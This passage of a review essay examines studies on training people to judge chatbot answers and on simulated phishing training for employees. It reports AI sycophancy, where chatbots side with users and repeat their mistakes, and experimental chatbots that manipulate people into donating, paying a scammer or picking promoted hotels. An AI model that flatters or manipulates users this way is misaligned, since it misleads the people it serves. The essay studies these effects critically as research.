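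The AI questionnaire thus did not detect the improvement in pupils' behaviour. Nobody had formally validated it for this age group, so the lack of correlations may be partly due to poor measurement.

In Estonia, by contrast, students who had read the longer text rated their knowledge of how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely higher than the control group did (about 3.4 versus 2.8 out of 4 on both questions), but then did no better with ChatGPT's solutions. They didn't report knowing significantly more about its limitations, although most of the text's examples were about them. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about these limitations.

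### Is practice the reason for the difference?

The French pupils practised and the Estonian students read, but much else was different too:

| | Puppart and Aru | *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 36, aged 18 and 19 | 116, aged 13 to 15 |
| Lesson | Text read alone online | Class workshop with explanations, discussion and practice |
| Length | About 4 minutes | 2 hours |
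| Time until the test | None | 2 days |
| Task | Maths puzzles with a fixed solution | Science problems with a live chatbot |
| Main measures | Right and wrong solutions accepted | Prompts used, follow-up questions, judgements, final answers |
| Assignment | Individual students, at random | Whole classes |

The French lesson was about thirty times as long, which alone might explain its better results. It also included explanations much like those in the Estonian text, and the control group had no lesson, so the study can't show whether pupils benefited from the practice, the explanations or two hours of a teacher's attention. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers would have to give another group the same material for the same length of time without the exercises.

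The French test also matched its lesson more closely than the Estonian test did. The French pupils practised judging and revising prompts, then did the same in the test two days later. The Estonian students read about invented references and biased outputs, then had to find errors in maths solutions, which the text hadn't taught them to do. The text did recommend asking follow-up questions, so it might have looked more effective if the researchers had counted those. The French workshop might have looked less effective if the researchers had tested pupils with screenshots of plausible wrong answers.

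Practice at finding an AI's errors can also fail. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 adults judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI classifier. Between two rounds of ten reviews, most participants did a "debugging" exercise. They examined eight pieces of advice, corrected the words the AI had highlighted as evidence, and said whether the advice was right. After each answer, they learned whether the advice had been right. A control group judged the same number of reviews without the exercise or any feedback.

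This exercise resembles breaking a model more closely than either school lesson, because participants hunted for errors and found out immediately whether there was one. The researchers expected them to get better at deciding when to follow the AI, but they didn't. When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% afterwards. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64% of the time before and 61% afterwards. Overall accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

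He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early gave people too low an opinion of it. The AI was wrong in half of the debugging examples but in only a fifth of the ordinary ones. Participants had underestimated it from the start, guessing that it was right about 6 times in 10 rather than 8, so practice with its errors was probably the wrong training for them. But the changes didn't differ significantly between the control group and those who did the exercise. The session lasted 51 minutes on average, and fatigue may explain some of the decline.

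The experiment involved adults and an older kind of AI, so it doesn't refute the French results. It does show that hands-on practice with feedback doesn't always improve people's judgement. One difference may be that the French pupils could improve a doubtful answer by asking the chatbot another question, while someone who doubts the AI's verdict on a hotel review has little to go on except her own hunch.

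### Short texts that did work

Reading has sometimes worked too. Puppart and Aru review three earlier studies with better results. In 2021, Chiang and Yin gave people a short text warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data, and overreliance fell significantly. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text about AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. That text was about as long as the Estonian one, so brevity alone can't explain why the Estonian text failed.

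Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot. Chiang and Yin's warning also told people when to be suspicious. A reader who knows that the AI does worse on unfamiliar data can follow it on familiar data and doubt it elsewhere. The Estonian text warned that ChatGPT's errors are unpredictable, which is true but doesn't tell a student which of eight solutions to reject. It did mention mistakes in mathematical and logical reasoning, but all eight solutions involved that kind of reasoning.

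The remaining study, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), did use a chatbot's output, and it tested even shorter texts on 400 US adults. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. For some, the advice ended with a sentence reminding them to verify it. On the logic questions, these people followed wrong advice less and right advice more than those who saw no reminder. The Estonian text did not produce this improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

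The reminder did not help people tell good advice from bad in the jar task, where they just moved their estimates less towards the advice. Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting the words the model was least sure of, and leaving out its final answer so people had to work it out from the explanation. These changes tended to make people rely less on both good and bad advice. The evidence that the reminder helps comes from only one of two tasks and two questions per person, so the result needs repeating before anyone builds a lesson on it. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a reminder they see every day.

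### Warnings on the screen

Many chatbot users already see such a reminder. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested one on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three fictional patients and then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other possible diagnosis was correct. They changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one.

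Students changed their diagnosis so rarely that there were few changes for the warning to prevent. The researchers had also made each case ambiguous, so the experiment measured students' willingness to follow advice but couldn't show whether they told good advice from bad. The warning may have encouraged students to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning gave an explanation, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .059).

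Patients may respond no more consistently. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 adults about made-up medical chats. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. This evidence is weak because the chats also differed in other ways and everyone saw them in the same order.

A much larger experiment tested warnings about a more specific fault. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot always took their side. Some people saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Another version of the banner added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

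Both warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither significantly changed how much people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, and their results don't rule out slightly larger benefits.

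Flattery about a quarrel is very different from a wrong date in an essay, and these outcomes were opinions and intentions, which can't be checked against a right answer. But one explanation that Ibrahim and colleagues offer could also apply to factual errors. People often accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, so they may not think a general warning is about them. If that is why warnings fail, an exercise in which a chatbot misleads the participants might help more than one in which they mislead the chatbot.

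## Practical training for adults

Instead of showing adults a warning banner, other researchers have had them practise something, such as playing the part of a language model, predicting its mistakes or writing prompts that discourage flattery. The shortest exercise took about 15 minutes, and the longest ran throughout a university course. None of the exercises involved attacking a model, and only some of the researchers recorded what people did afterwards.

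### Playing the part of a language model

LLMimic, the exercise in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, takes people through the three stages of training a chatbot. They predict the next word of a text, then imitate sample answers to users' questions, and finally choose between two acceptable answers, trying to pick the one with the higher reward. A wrong choice worsens their score, and they get a short explanation after each answer, for instance of why models make things up. The exercise also covers manipulation by having participants produce persuasive messages about losing weight and showing them how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details.

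Of the 274 US adults in the experiment, 141 did the exercise and 133 watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money without naming any cause, much as a scammer might. The third helped people choose a hotel in New York and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". The table gives the share of people who paid or chose the promoted hotel:

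| Chatbot | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a charity donation | 75.9% (41 of 54) | 69.2% (36 of 52) |
| Asks for money without a cause | 32.4% (11 of 34) | 26.2% (11 of 42) |
| Promotes a hotel | 60.0% (27 of 45) | 44.7% (21 of 47) |
| All three | 59.4% (79 of 133) | 48.2% (68 of 141) |

The difference wasn't significant for any single chatbot. Across all three, the odds of giving in were 42% lower after LLMimic (p = .045), after the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds. The overall effect narrowly missed significance (p = .053) in a further analysis of why the exercise worked. This is some evidence that a short exercise changed behaviour, but a few different decisions could have changed the result. The participants also knew that nobody would take their money, although the researchers had asked them to act as if the payments were real.

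It is less clear that people became better at telling good requests from bad ones. Payment rates for the charity and the scammer were both 6 or 7 percentage points lower after LLMimic than after the video. If we treat the donation as the request to accept and the scam as the one to refuse, discrimination (d′) is 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after LLMimic, while response bias (c) moves from −0.12 to +0.07. The calculation is rough, because different people talked to each chatbot and nobody is obliged to give to charity. But LLMimic seems to have made people more reluctant in general, and the researchers acknowledge that it may also make them resist beneficial persuasion.

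The study did find signs of discernment. Among the people who paid, those who had done LLMimic gave more to the charity ($72 on average, against $63) and less to the scammer ($43 against $61), though only 11 people in each group paid the scammer anything. A more interesting sign is that people who had done LLMimic spent longer with the hotel chatbot (9.5 minutes against 7.0). They may have been comparing the options more carefully, which is closer to checking than a flat refusal is.

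The exercise clearly raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy (55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group). The largest difference was in how well they thought they could explain the training of AI. They didn't feel significantly better able to notice or prevent AI's influence on their decisions. Trust fell about equally in both groups, and neither trust nor self-rated literacy predicted who gave in, so the questionnaires didn't measure whatever had changed, as with the French pupils.

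We also can't tell whether playing the model mattered. LLMimic taught people about manipulation, while the control group's video was about the history of AI, so simply reading about manipulative chatbots might have worked just as well. The researchers recommend a more closely matched control group for future studies.

### Learning where a model fails

Chiang and Yin briefly warned people about one kind of case in which to doubt an AI, but a more detailed lesson could cover many kinds.

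Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to automate such teaching. Their algorithm compares people's mistakes with the AI's and looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should use it. A language model describes each group as a rule, and people study these rules before they start work. The training improved people's accuracy by 5.2% compared with no training when they looked for traffic lights in noisy pictures taken from a car, but it had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model.

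*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why teaching people about the language model's errors had failed. The errors might have been too scattered to form patterns, the algorithm might have described the patterns badly, or people might have learned something that the researchers' measure missed.

To look for patterns, Stringham and colleagues sorted test questions by school subject or mathematical skill and calculated two numbers for each group:

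- coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers;
- error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group.

A group with high coverage accounts for many of the model's errors. If a group has a high error ratio, users lose few right answers by avoiding the model for that group. The researchers considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model gets at least one in three of the group's questions wrong.

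In a collection of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, with 11.2% of its errors. As models improve, there may be fewer simple rules to teach people about where chatbots fail, and someone who follows all of them may still be unprepared for most errors.

The algorithm's descriptions were a more likely cause. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), they scored at most 3.25 for how well they captured the known patterns. Stringham and colleagues found that descriptions scoring 3 often left out something important. Showing a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better. So participants in the earlier study probably learned rules that were vague or partly wrong.

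### Predicting errors

Mozannar and colleagues judged their teaching by how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues instead propose testing whether people can predict when the AI will be wrong. Participants say whether they would use the AI for each question, and the researchers compare each choice with whether the AI answers correctly.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a chatbot attempts six additions and six linear equations, and gets five additions and two equations right. The equations have an error ratio of 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and a coverage of 4 ÷ 5 = 80%, so they are well worth teaching about.

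Before any teaching, our user would use the chatbot for all 12 questions. This is the correct choice for the 7 questions it gets right, and if she copies all its answers, her test score is also 7. She then learns the rule "do not use the chatbot for linear equations". She now chooses correctly for 9 questions, 5 additions and 4 equations. But she is poor at algebra and solves only 2 of the 6 equations herself, so her test score is still 7 even though she has learned when the chatbot fails.

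Stringham and colleagues tried their measure on 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Each considered the same 20 questions before and after learning about the model's strengths and weaknesses. The researchers used the automatically generated descriptions from the 2023 study without correcting any flaws. Even so, 18 of the 20 participants predicted the model's failures better afterwards, and the average improvement was large (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = .0009). People without graduate training in computer science improved more than those with it.

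There was no control group, however, so some people might have done better only because they were considering the same questions again. Although predictions improved on average, they got worse in some subjects. The share of correct predictions rose from 60% to 92% for elementary maths, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. In the subjects where predictions got worse, people seem to have applied descriptions that didn't fit the question. A rule such as "the model is bad at maths" is easy to remember, but a user still has to decide whether a question about probability in a medical test counts as maths.

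The proposed measure is useful because it separates knowledge about the AI from knowledge of the subject, but it doesn't measure reliance. A person who predicts that a chatbot will fail may use it anyway if she has no other way to get an answer, and Stringham and colleagues call this an open problem. Participants also chose before they saw the AI's answer, while an ordinary user more often has to judge a plausible-sounding answer she has already seen.

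Researchers who use this measure also need to report separately how often people predict failures and successes. Otherwise, someone who always trusts a mostly accurate chatbot will seem like a good judge of it.

### Prompting against flattery

Chatbots tend to take their users' side, which researchers call sycophancy, and this can also make their factual advice less accurate. If a person tells a chatbot what she thinks before asking for advice, it may repeat her mistake and seem to confirm it independently.

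*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether people could learn to prevent this. The 60 participants were about 50 years old on average and had little experience with chatbots. They worked on four imaginary survival situations, two before the training and two after. In each, they ranked items by importance, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version, which the researchers compared with an expert ranking.

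All 60 participants watched a video about AI that also warned of sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them general tips on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to keep their own assumptions out of a prompt, ask the chatbot for criticism and request evidence. The experiment tested whether specific practice adds anything to a warning and general advice.

The specific training made the chatbot much less likely to put a wrongly chosen item in the same position as the user had (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But wrong items were no less likely to appear somewhere in its recommendations. For example, if a trained user mistakenly ranked a mirror second, the chatbot might move it to fifth place instead of dropping it from the list.

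Koyuturk and colleagues describe the reduced copying as an improvement in the AI's advice, but the improvement is narrow. They don't report that the recommendations came closer to the experts' ranking overall, and the training had no significant effect on people's final answers. Before the training, the chatbot's ordering of wrong items was already closer to the user's in the group that later learned to prompt against flattery, so some of the later drop in copying could be a return to a more typical level.

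The more of a participant's mistakes the chatbot repeated, the worse its advice and her final ranking were. People who began with poor rankings, and so most needed correction, also tended to get worse advice.

One explanation is that participants didn't use the techniques they had learned. Koyuturk and colleagues haven't yet analysed which prompting strategies people adopted. Another is that good prompts can't fully solve the problem. Once a user's wrong items are in the conversation, a language model may repeat them because they are prominent in the text, even if she has asked it to be critical. She could avoid this, at least for the first answer, by keeping her ranking to herself until the chatbot has produced its own.

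Prompting against flattery and Bent's grading exercise both teach people that a chatbot's answer depends on what they say to it. A teacher could connect the two by asking students who had talked a chatbot into a higher grade how they might accidentally sway it when they ask it to review an essay.

### Thinking first, checking, or using a chatbot freely

*Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (Islam, Akgun and Billah, 2026) describes an undergraduate course on visualising data that included practice. All the students used Qwen 2.5 Coder, a small language model that could run on their own laptops. The researchers picked a model that was helpful but made visible mistakes, so that students would have reasons to check it.

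Students were randomly assigned to one of three ways of working on the same tasks. One group had to think through each task and draft an approach before asking the AI. Another could ask at any time but had to check the output against the course materials and justify what they used. The third could use the AI as they liked.

A questionnaire measured how credible students found the AI, including how willing they were to rely on it and how much they felt they needed to verify its output. The 42 students who completed all three surveys began with similar scores. At the end of the course, the average score, adjusted for initial scores, was 5.65 in the group that had to think first, 6.22 in the group that had to verify, and 6.60 in the group with free use. Only the difference between the think-first and free-use groups was significant (p = .006).

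Every group used the same weak model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's weakness helped. The result for free use gives reason to doubt that it did. By the middle of the course, students who used the model freely found the AI more credible than they had at the start, even though the model was chosen for its visible errors. Seeing mistakes during ordinary work doesn't seem to have been enough to lower their ratings as a group. But some said they had become more careful, and one had realised that "AI can sound convincing even when it is wrong".

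The lower ratings in the group that thought first could reflect better judgement. A student who has her own solution can compare it with the AI's and notice where they differ, as the children with the grid puzzles did. But the instruction to think first also implied that teachers regarded the AI as a secondary resource, and students may have answered the survey accordingly. Islam and colleagues didn't measure how often students checked the AI's output or accepted its errors, but suggest using prompt logs and revision histories to do so.

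Using a weak model can also give people the wrong idea about strong ones. One student reasoned that if small models hallucinate this much, bigger ones must do so even more. Bigger models generally hallucinate less, though their mistakes may be harder to spot. An organiser who uses a weak model should therefore let people compare it with the one they normally use.

### Learning that most people miss the errors

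A London business school gave students a harder test of finding errors. In Dang and Nguyen's *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, 211 second-year students assessed ChatGPT's answer to a question in their econometrics coursework, and only 20% identified the false information in it. According to the same researchers' article in Innovation News Network, *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*, that part of the coursework was worth 15% of the grade, and the instructions were to evaluate the economics and ignore the style.

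These students had time, teaching materials and a good reason to find the error, but most still missed it. Those with stronger academic and writing skills did better, as did those more sceptical of AI.

In a small experiment reported in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, Dang and Nguyen sent students one of two randomly assigned versions of a survey. They did this two months after the coursework, when everyone had already received the solutions. One version began by stating that only a minority of their fellow students had detected the AI's errors, and the other left this out.

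The researchers write that students who read the statement were less confident that they could detect AI errors and more worried about them. The averages printed in the paper show the opposite. On a scale from 1 to 4, the paper lists average confidence as 3.35 for students who had read the statement and 1.69 for the others. The researchers' account in Innovation News Network matches the paper's text, so the columns of the table are probably swapped. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes, and only 43 students answered the survey, so the result is at best a hint that the information had an effect.

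Students who think they can spot errors when four in five of their classmates couldn't may check too little. If the effect is real, learning about their classmates' results could correct this. To keep players from becoming overconfident after a game against a chatbot, an organiser could ask them to judge a set of plausible answers, then show everyone how many errors the group missed.

But the survey measured only confidence, worry and interest in further training, and that interest was high in both groups. Nobody tested whether the students who had read the statement found more errors in the next answer they saw.

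### Trained doctors who received flawed advice

Far longer training doesn't make people immune to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's registration, as reproduced in DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, required the training to include hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation.

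The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult both GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional sources. Half of the doctors received the model's original recommendations. The other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six patients. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted the AI.

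Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's preferred diagnosis was also correct more often, by an adjusted 18.3 points. If the inserted errors affected only the scores for the three patients they concerned, those scores must have been about 28 points lower.

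The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to bad advice, but it can't show whether their 20 hours of AI training helped, because every participant had the training and the researchers randomised only the quality of the advice. Untrained doctors might have lost 30 points where these lost 14, or they might have lost the same.

It is also somewhat uncertain how much of the difference is due to overreliance. For the three patients where the other doctors had misleading recommendations, the comparison group had helpful ones, so part of the gap may come from missing good advice. A third group without AI, like the one in the Berlin experiment with 56 students, would have shown whether flawed recommendations made doctors perform worse than they would have alone.

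*Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025) is a related trial, registered to compare doctors with and without access to GPT-4o. All the doctors would have completed at least ten hours of training, so this trial, too, can show whether AI helps trained doctors but not whether the training helps.

Medical students seem to find it hard to notice when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Their accuracy improved overall, but it fell for 26 of them. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had affected their answers, but not whether it had helped or hurt.

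### What changed, and how close the exercises came to an attack

Only a few of these studies measured behaviour, and none found a clear improvement in how well people told a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones:

| What people practised or learned | Behaviour | Knowledge or attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a model in training | Gave in to chatbots less often, including one that asked for charity | Rated their AI literacy higher; trust fell as much as in the control group |
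| Where an AI fails | More accurate with traffic lights; no change with a language model | Predicted a language model's errors better, but without a control group |
| Prompting against flattery | Chatbot copied their wrong rankings less exactly; final answers no better | Not reported |
| Thinking before asking the AI | Not measured | Found the AI less credible than students with free use did |
| How few classmates found an error | Not measured | Probably less confident and more worried |
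| 20 hours of AI training for doctors | Still worse with flawed advice; effect of the training unknown | Not reported |

LLMimic has the best evidence of a change in what people did when a language model tried to influence them. It is also among the exercises least like an attack, because participants tried to give the answers that a well-trained model would give. It shows that people can become harder to persuade without ever making a model fail. None of the researchers compared this approach with attacking a model, so it is unknown which works better.

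The econometrics coursework comes closest to breaking a model in one respect, because students had to look for a fault. However, they didn't cause the fault, and most never found it. A false statement in a well-written answer is harder to notice than a revealed password, so a student who misses it may believe the answer was correct until the teacher publishes the solution.

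## Employees trained with simulated phishing emails

Employees who fall for a simulated phishing email learn of their mistake within seconds, unlike the students who missed the error in their econometrics coursework. Phishing emails are fraudulent messages meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link, opening an infected file or typing in a password. In embedded phishing training, an employer sends its staff harmless imitations without telling them when. Only those who click are taken to a web page explaining that the email was a test and how to recognise the next one.

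Research on simulated phishing is the largest body of field evidence on whether people become more careful after failing. Researchers have recorded what tens of thousands of employees did during ordinary work, over months and often with a control group. However, the employees don't attack anything, and no AI model is involved.

### Eight months at UC San Diego Health

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an experiment with 19,789 employees of a large medical centre in California. Each employee received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. The ten different emails each had their own lure, the story meant to make people click. Clicking the link counted as a failure.

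The employer randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950 people each. People in the control group who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson, either a page of text or an interactive exercise with questions. Two of these groups got general advice, and the other two got a lesson about the email they had just clicked on.

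Failure rates in the groups with lessons were on average 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but the lure mattered far more than the lesson. The table shows failure rates for six of the ten emails, with a simple average for the four groups that had lessons:

| Subject of the fake email | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
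| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

If the employer had sent the vacation email in January and the password email in October, it could have reported that training almost eliminated clicking. Anyone who tests people with chatbot answers before and after a workshop could make the same mistake, because a few errors that are easier to spot in the second test would look like learning.

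The lesson had a larger effect on the people who saw it than the 1.7-point difference suggests. Employees saw a lesson only after clicking, so nearly all of that difference must come from those who had clicked before. Their share rose from about 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. If it averaged about 30%, the lesson cut failures among these people by roughly 6 points. That would still be a small effect compared with a lure that fools three people in ten.

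Avoiding earlier fake emails was also a poor predictor of avoiding later ones. Hundreds of employees resisted seven fake emails and then clicked on the eighth. A person who spots one planted error in a chatbot's answer may likewise miss the next, so a workshop that helps only those who failed the first test would leave out many others who need help.

The employees also had to complete an online security course every year, much of it about phishing. Ho and colleagues checked whether employees who had taken the course recently clicked less, and found no relation. Each additional 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of failing by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), a very slight decrease, whereas the odds should rise if the course's benefit fades. Since everyone had to take the course, the researchers couldn't compare trained with untrained staff. The course might have made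 everyone a little more careful permanently, though it would be surprising if the benefit didn't fade at all in a year.

### Most people closed the lesson

Employees clicked on fake emails and reached a lesson 15,332 times. More than half of these visits ended within 10 seconds, and people completed the lesson in only 24% of them. People completed 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate. They had presumably opened the email to get some work done, and the lesson interrupted them.

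Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had received interactive lessons but hadn't completed one. Self-selection could explain this difference. Employees could close the lesson with one click, so those who answered every question were probably more conscientious than their colleagues and might have clicked on fewer phishing links anyway.

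Ho and colleagues reply that conscientious people should also be more likely to complete the text lessons, and those who did so were no better afterwards than those who didn't. This is reasonable, but it assumes that both kinds of lesson select for conscientious people equally strongly. People completed 33% of the general text lessons, which only required pressing a button at the end of the page, and 16% of the general interactive ones, so the people who completed the interactive lessons may well be a more unusual group.

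*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in the records of 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 fake emails between 2016 and 2020. People who engaged with the lesson were more likely to keep clicking than those who dismissed it. The researchers suspect that making a mistake without consequences emboldened them. As in the other study, self-selection could have affected the result, so we can't tell from either study what would happen if everyone finished the lesson.

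Two employers came closer to testing this by making lessons compulsory. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a Swiss company required some employees to take a lesson after they had failed two tests, but this brought no significant improvement. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), an American company required staff to complete their training before the test.

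### Compulsory exercises before the test

The experiment included 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. About half watched videos on phishing and took a quiz. Most of the others did the same and then practised finding the suspicious details in sample emails. A control group of 462 had no training until the experiment was over. Within three months, everyone received one fake email.

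The click rate was 10.6% after the videos, 10.4% after the videos and exercises, and 9.8% without training. Rozema and Davis conclude that the training was ineffective. As with the Estonian text about ChatGPT, the title is more definite than the data justify. Because the control group was small, a 95% confidence interval for the change in click rate, calculated from the published rates, runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 3.5, which includes a benefit as large as the one in California.

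The comparison between the two kinds of training is more relevant here and much more precise, with about 6,000 people in each group. Practice at finding suspicious details added almost nothing to watching videos, so being hands-on is evidently not enough to make an exercise change behaviour.

The training may have helped against the most convincing emails. Its effect was 9 to 10 percentage points more favourable for hard lures than for easy ones. The researchers call the overall interaction between training and difficulty non-significant, although its p-value is .014, which most researchers would count as significant. But I would not rely much on this result until it is replicated, because only about 170 people in the control group could have received a hard lure, and in the same analysis training appears to increase clicks on easy ones.

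### When the lesson seemed to do harm

The most discouraging experiment is reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021). Over 15 months, 14,733 employees at a company of more than 56,000 each received eight fake phishing emails. Half of them saw a lesson whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and the other half saw no lessons.

The employees who could receive lessons later took more dangerous actions than the control group (2,730 compared with 2,155). That is about 4.6% of the fake emails they received, compared with 3.7%. More of them also clicked on two or more emails (801 compared with 647). Both groups were large and randomly assigned, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

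In a survey after the experiment, 43% of respondents who remembered the lesson page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% of them agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Feeling safe may have led some employees to click, but the survey doesn't establish this, and only 151 people completed it. Interviews in the 2024 experiment similarly revealed that some employees had mistaken the test for a real attack and thought the lesson page meant that the IT department had stopped it.

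People who break a chatbot at an organised event could draw a similar conclusion. If the organiser says the developers will use the results to fix the model, participants may assume somebody has dealt with the problem.

The same company also put warnings above some of the fake emails, which greatly reduced clicks. In groups of about equal size, employees clicked 3,964 times on emails without a warning, 1,427 times on those with a short one and 1,289 times on those with a detailed one. The general warnings that researchers tested on chatbot users had little or no effect, probably in part because they appear whether or not an answer is wrong. The email warnings marked individual messages, all of them fake in this experiment. A real filter would sometimes mark honest emails too, and people might then start to ignore its warnings.

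### Reminding people may matter more than teaching them

The 2024 experiment tested which part of embedded training works. Over about six weeks, 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company each received three fake phishing emails, at least two weeks apart. Some of those who failed saw a lesson immediately. Others got no lesson, but an email the next morning told them that they had failed a test and would have to take a course if they failed again. The control group received neither the lesson nor the follow-up email.

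Of the people who fell for at least one email, 7.9% in the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the lesson and 1.5% of those who received the next-day email. The last two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they entered their details on a fake website, and the email group clicked on fewer links than the lesson group. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people of the threat, since an email with no lesson in it did as well as the lesson.

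This is plausible, and it fits how little of the lesson most people read. But the next-day email also threatened employees with a compulsory course and went to their managers. Fear of a second email to the manager might explain much of the first email's effect.

Unlike the trained employees, the control group also didn't know that it had failed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed a bad assistant as readily as a good one until they learned that its answers had been wrong. The trained employees may similarly have benefited just from finding out that an email they had trusted was fake. If so, a short "that answer was wrong" might work as well in a chatbot exercise as a long explanation of language models, but nobody has tested this.

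In the same experiment, sending people to the lesson a day later worked as well as showing it right away, so immediate teaching seems less important than trainers assume. Promising a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email didn't improve behaviour.

### The case for training

Early trials gave much better results. *Results from “Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft”* (Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru, 2009) presented one with 515 students and staff. At the start, 48.4% of the people in the training groups and 52.3% of the control group clicked on a fake email. Those in the training groups who clicked saw a one-page cartoon about how to protect themselves. On day 28, 24.5% of the people in the training groups clicked on a fake email, compared with 44.2% of the control group.

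This trial also checked whether training made people avoid honest emails, which most later trials ignored. By day 28, the training groups clicked on links in honest emails 34% of the time and the control group 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures cover only 256 people, apparently those who had clicked on the first fake email, so training could have reduced clicks on honest emails by as much as 18 points without the trial detecting it. But clicks on fakes fell much more than clicks on honest emails, which is what we would expect if people had become better at telling them apart. In an earlier laboratory study by some of the same researchers, reading about fraudulent websites helped people recognise them but also made them reject more honest ones.

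The participants in the 2009 trial were volunteers for a study about identity theft, and they probably read the cartoon with more interest than a nurse would during a shift. Two of the researchers later helped found a company that sells the training. Neither fact makes the result wrong. The trial had a control group, and the effect was about ten times as large as the one in California. The result may show how much embedded training can help people who want it.

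Other evidence for training comes from employers' falling click rates. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021), for example, reports a steady decline over about a year of fake emails. Such a trend is hard to interpret without an untrained group that receives the same emails, because the choice of lure mattered so much in California.

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 69 studies of security training of all kinds. Training had a large effect on things thought to predict behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes (d = 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.46). The effect on behaviour itself was about a third as large and not statistically significant (d = 0.36, −0.09 to 0.80).

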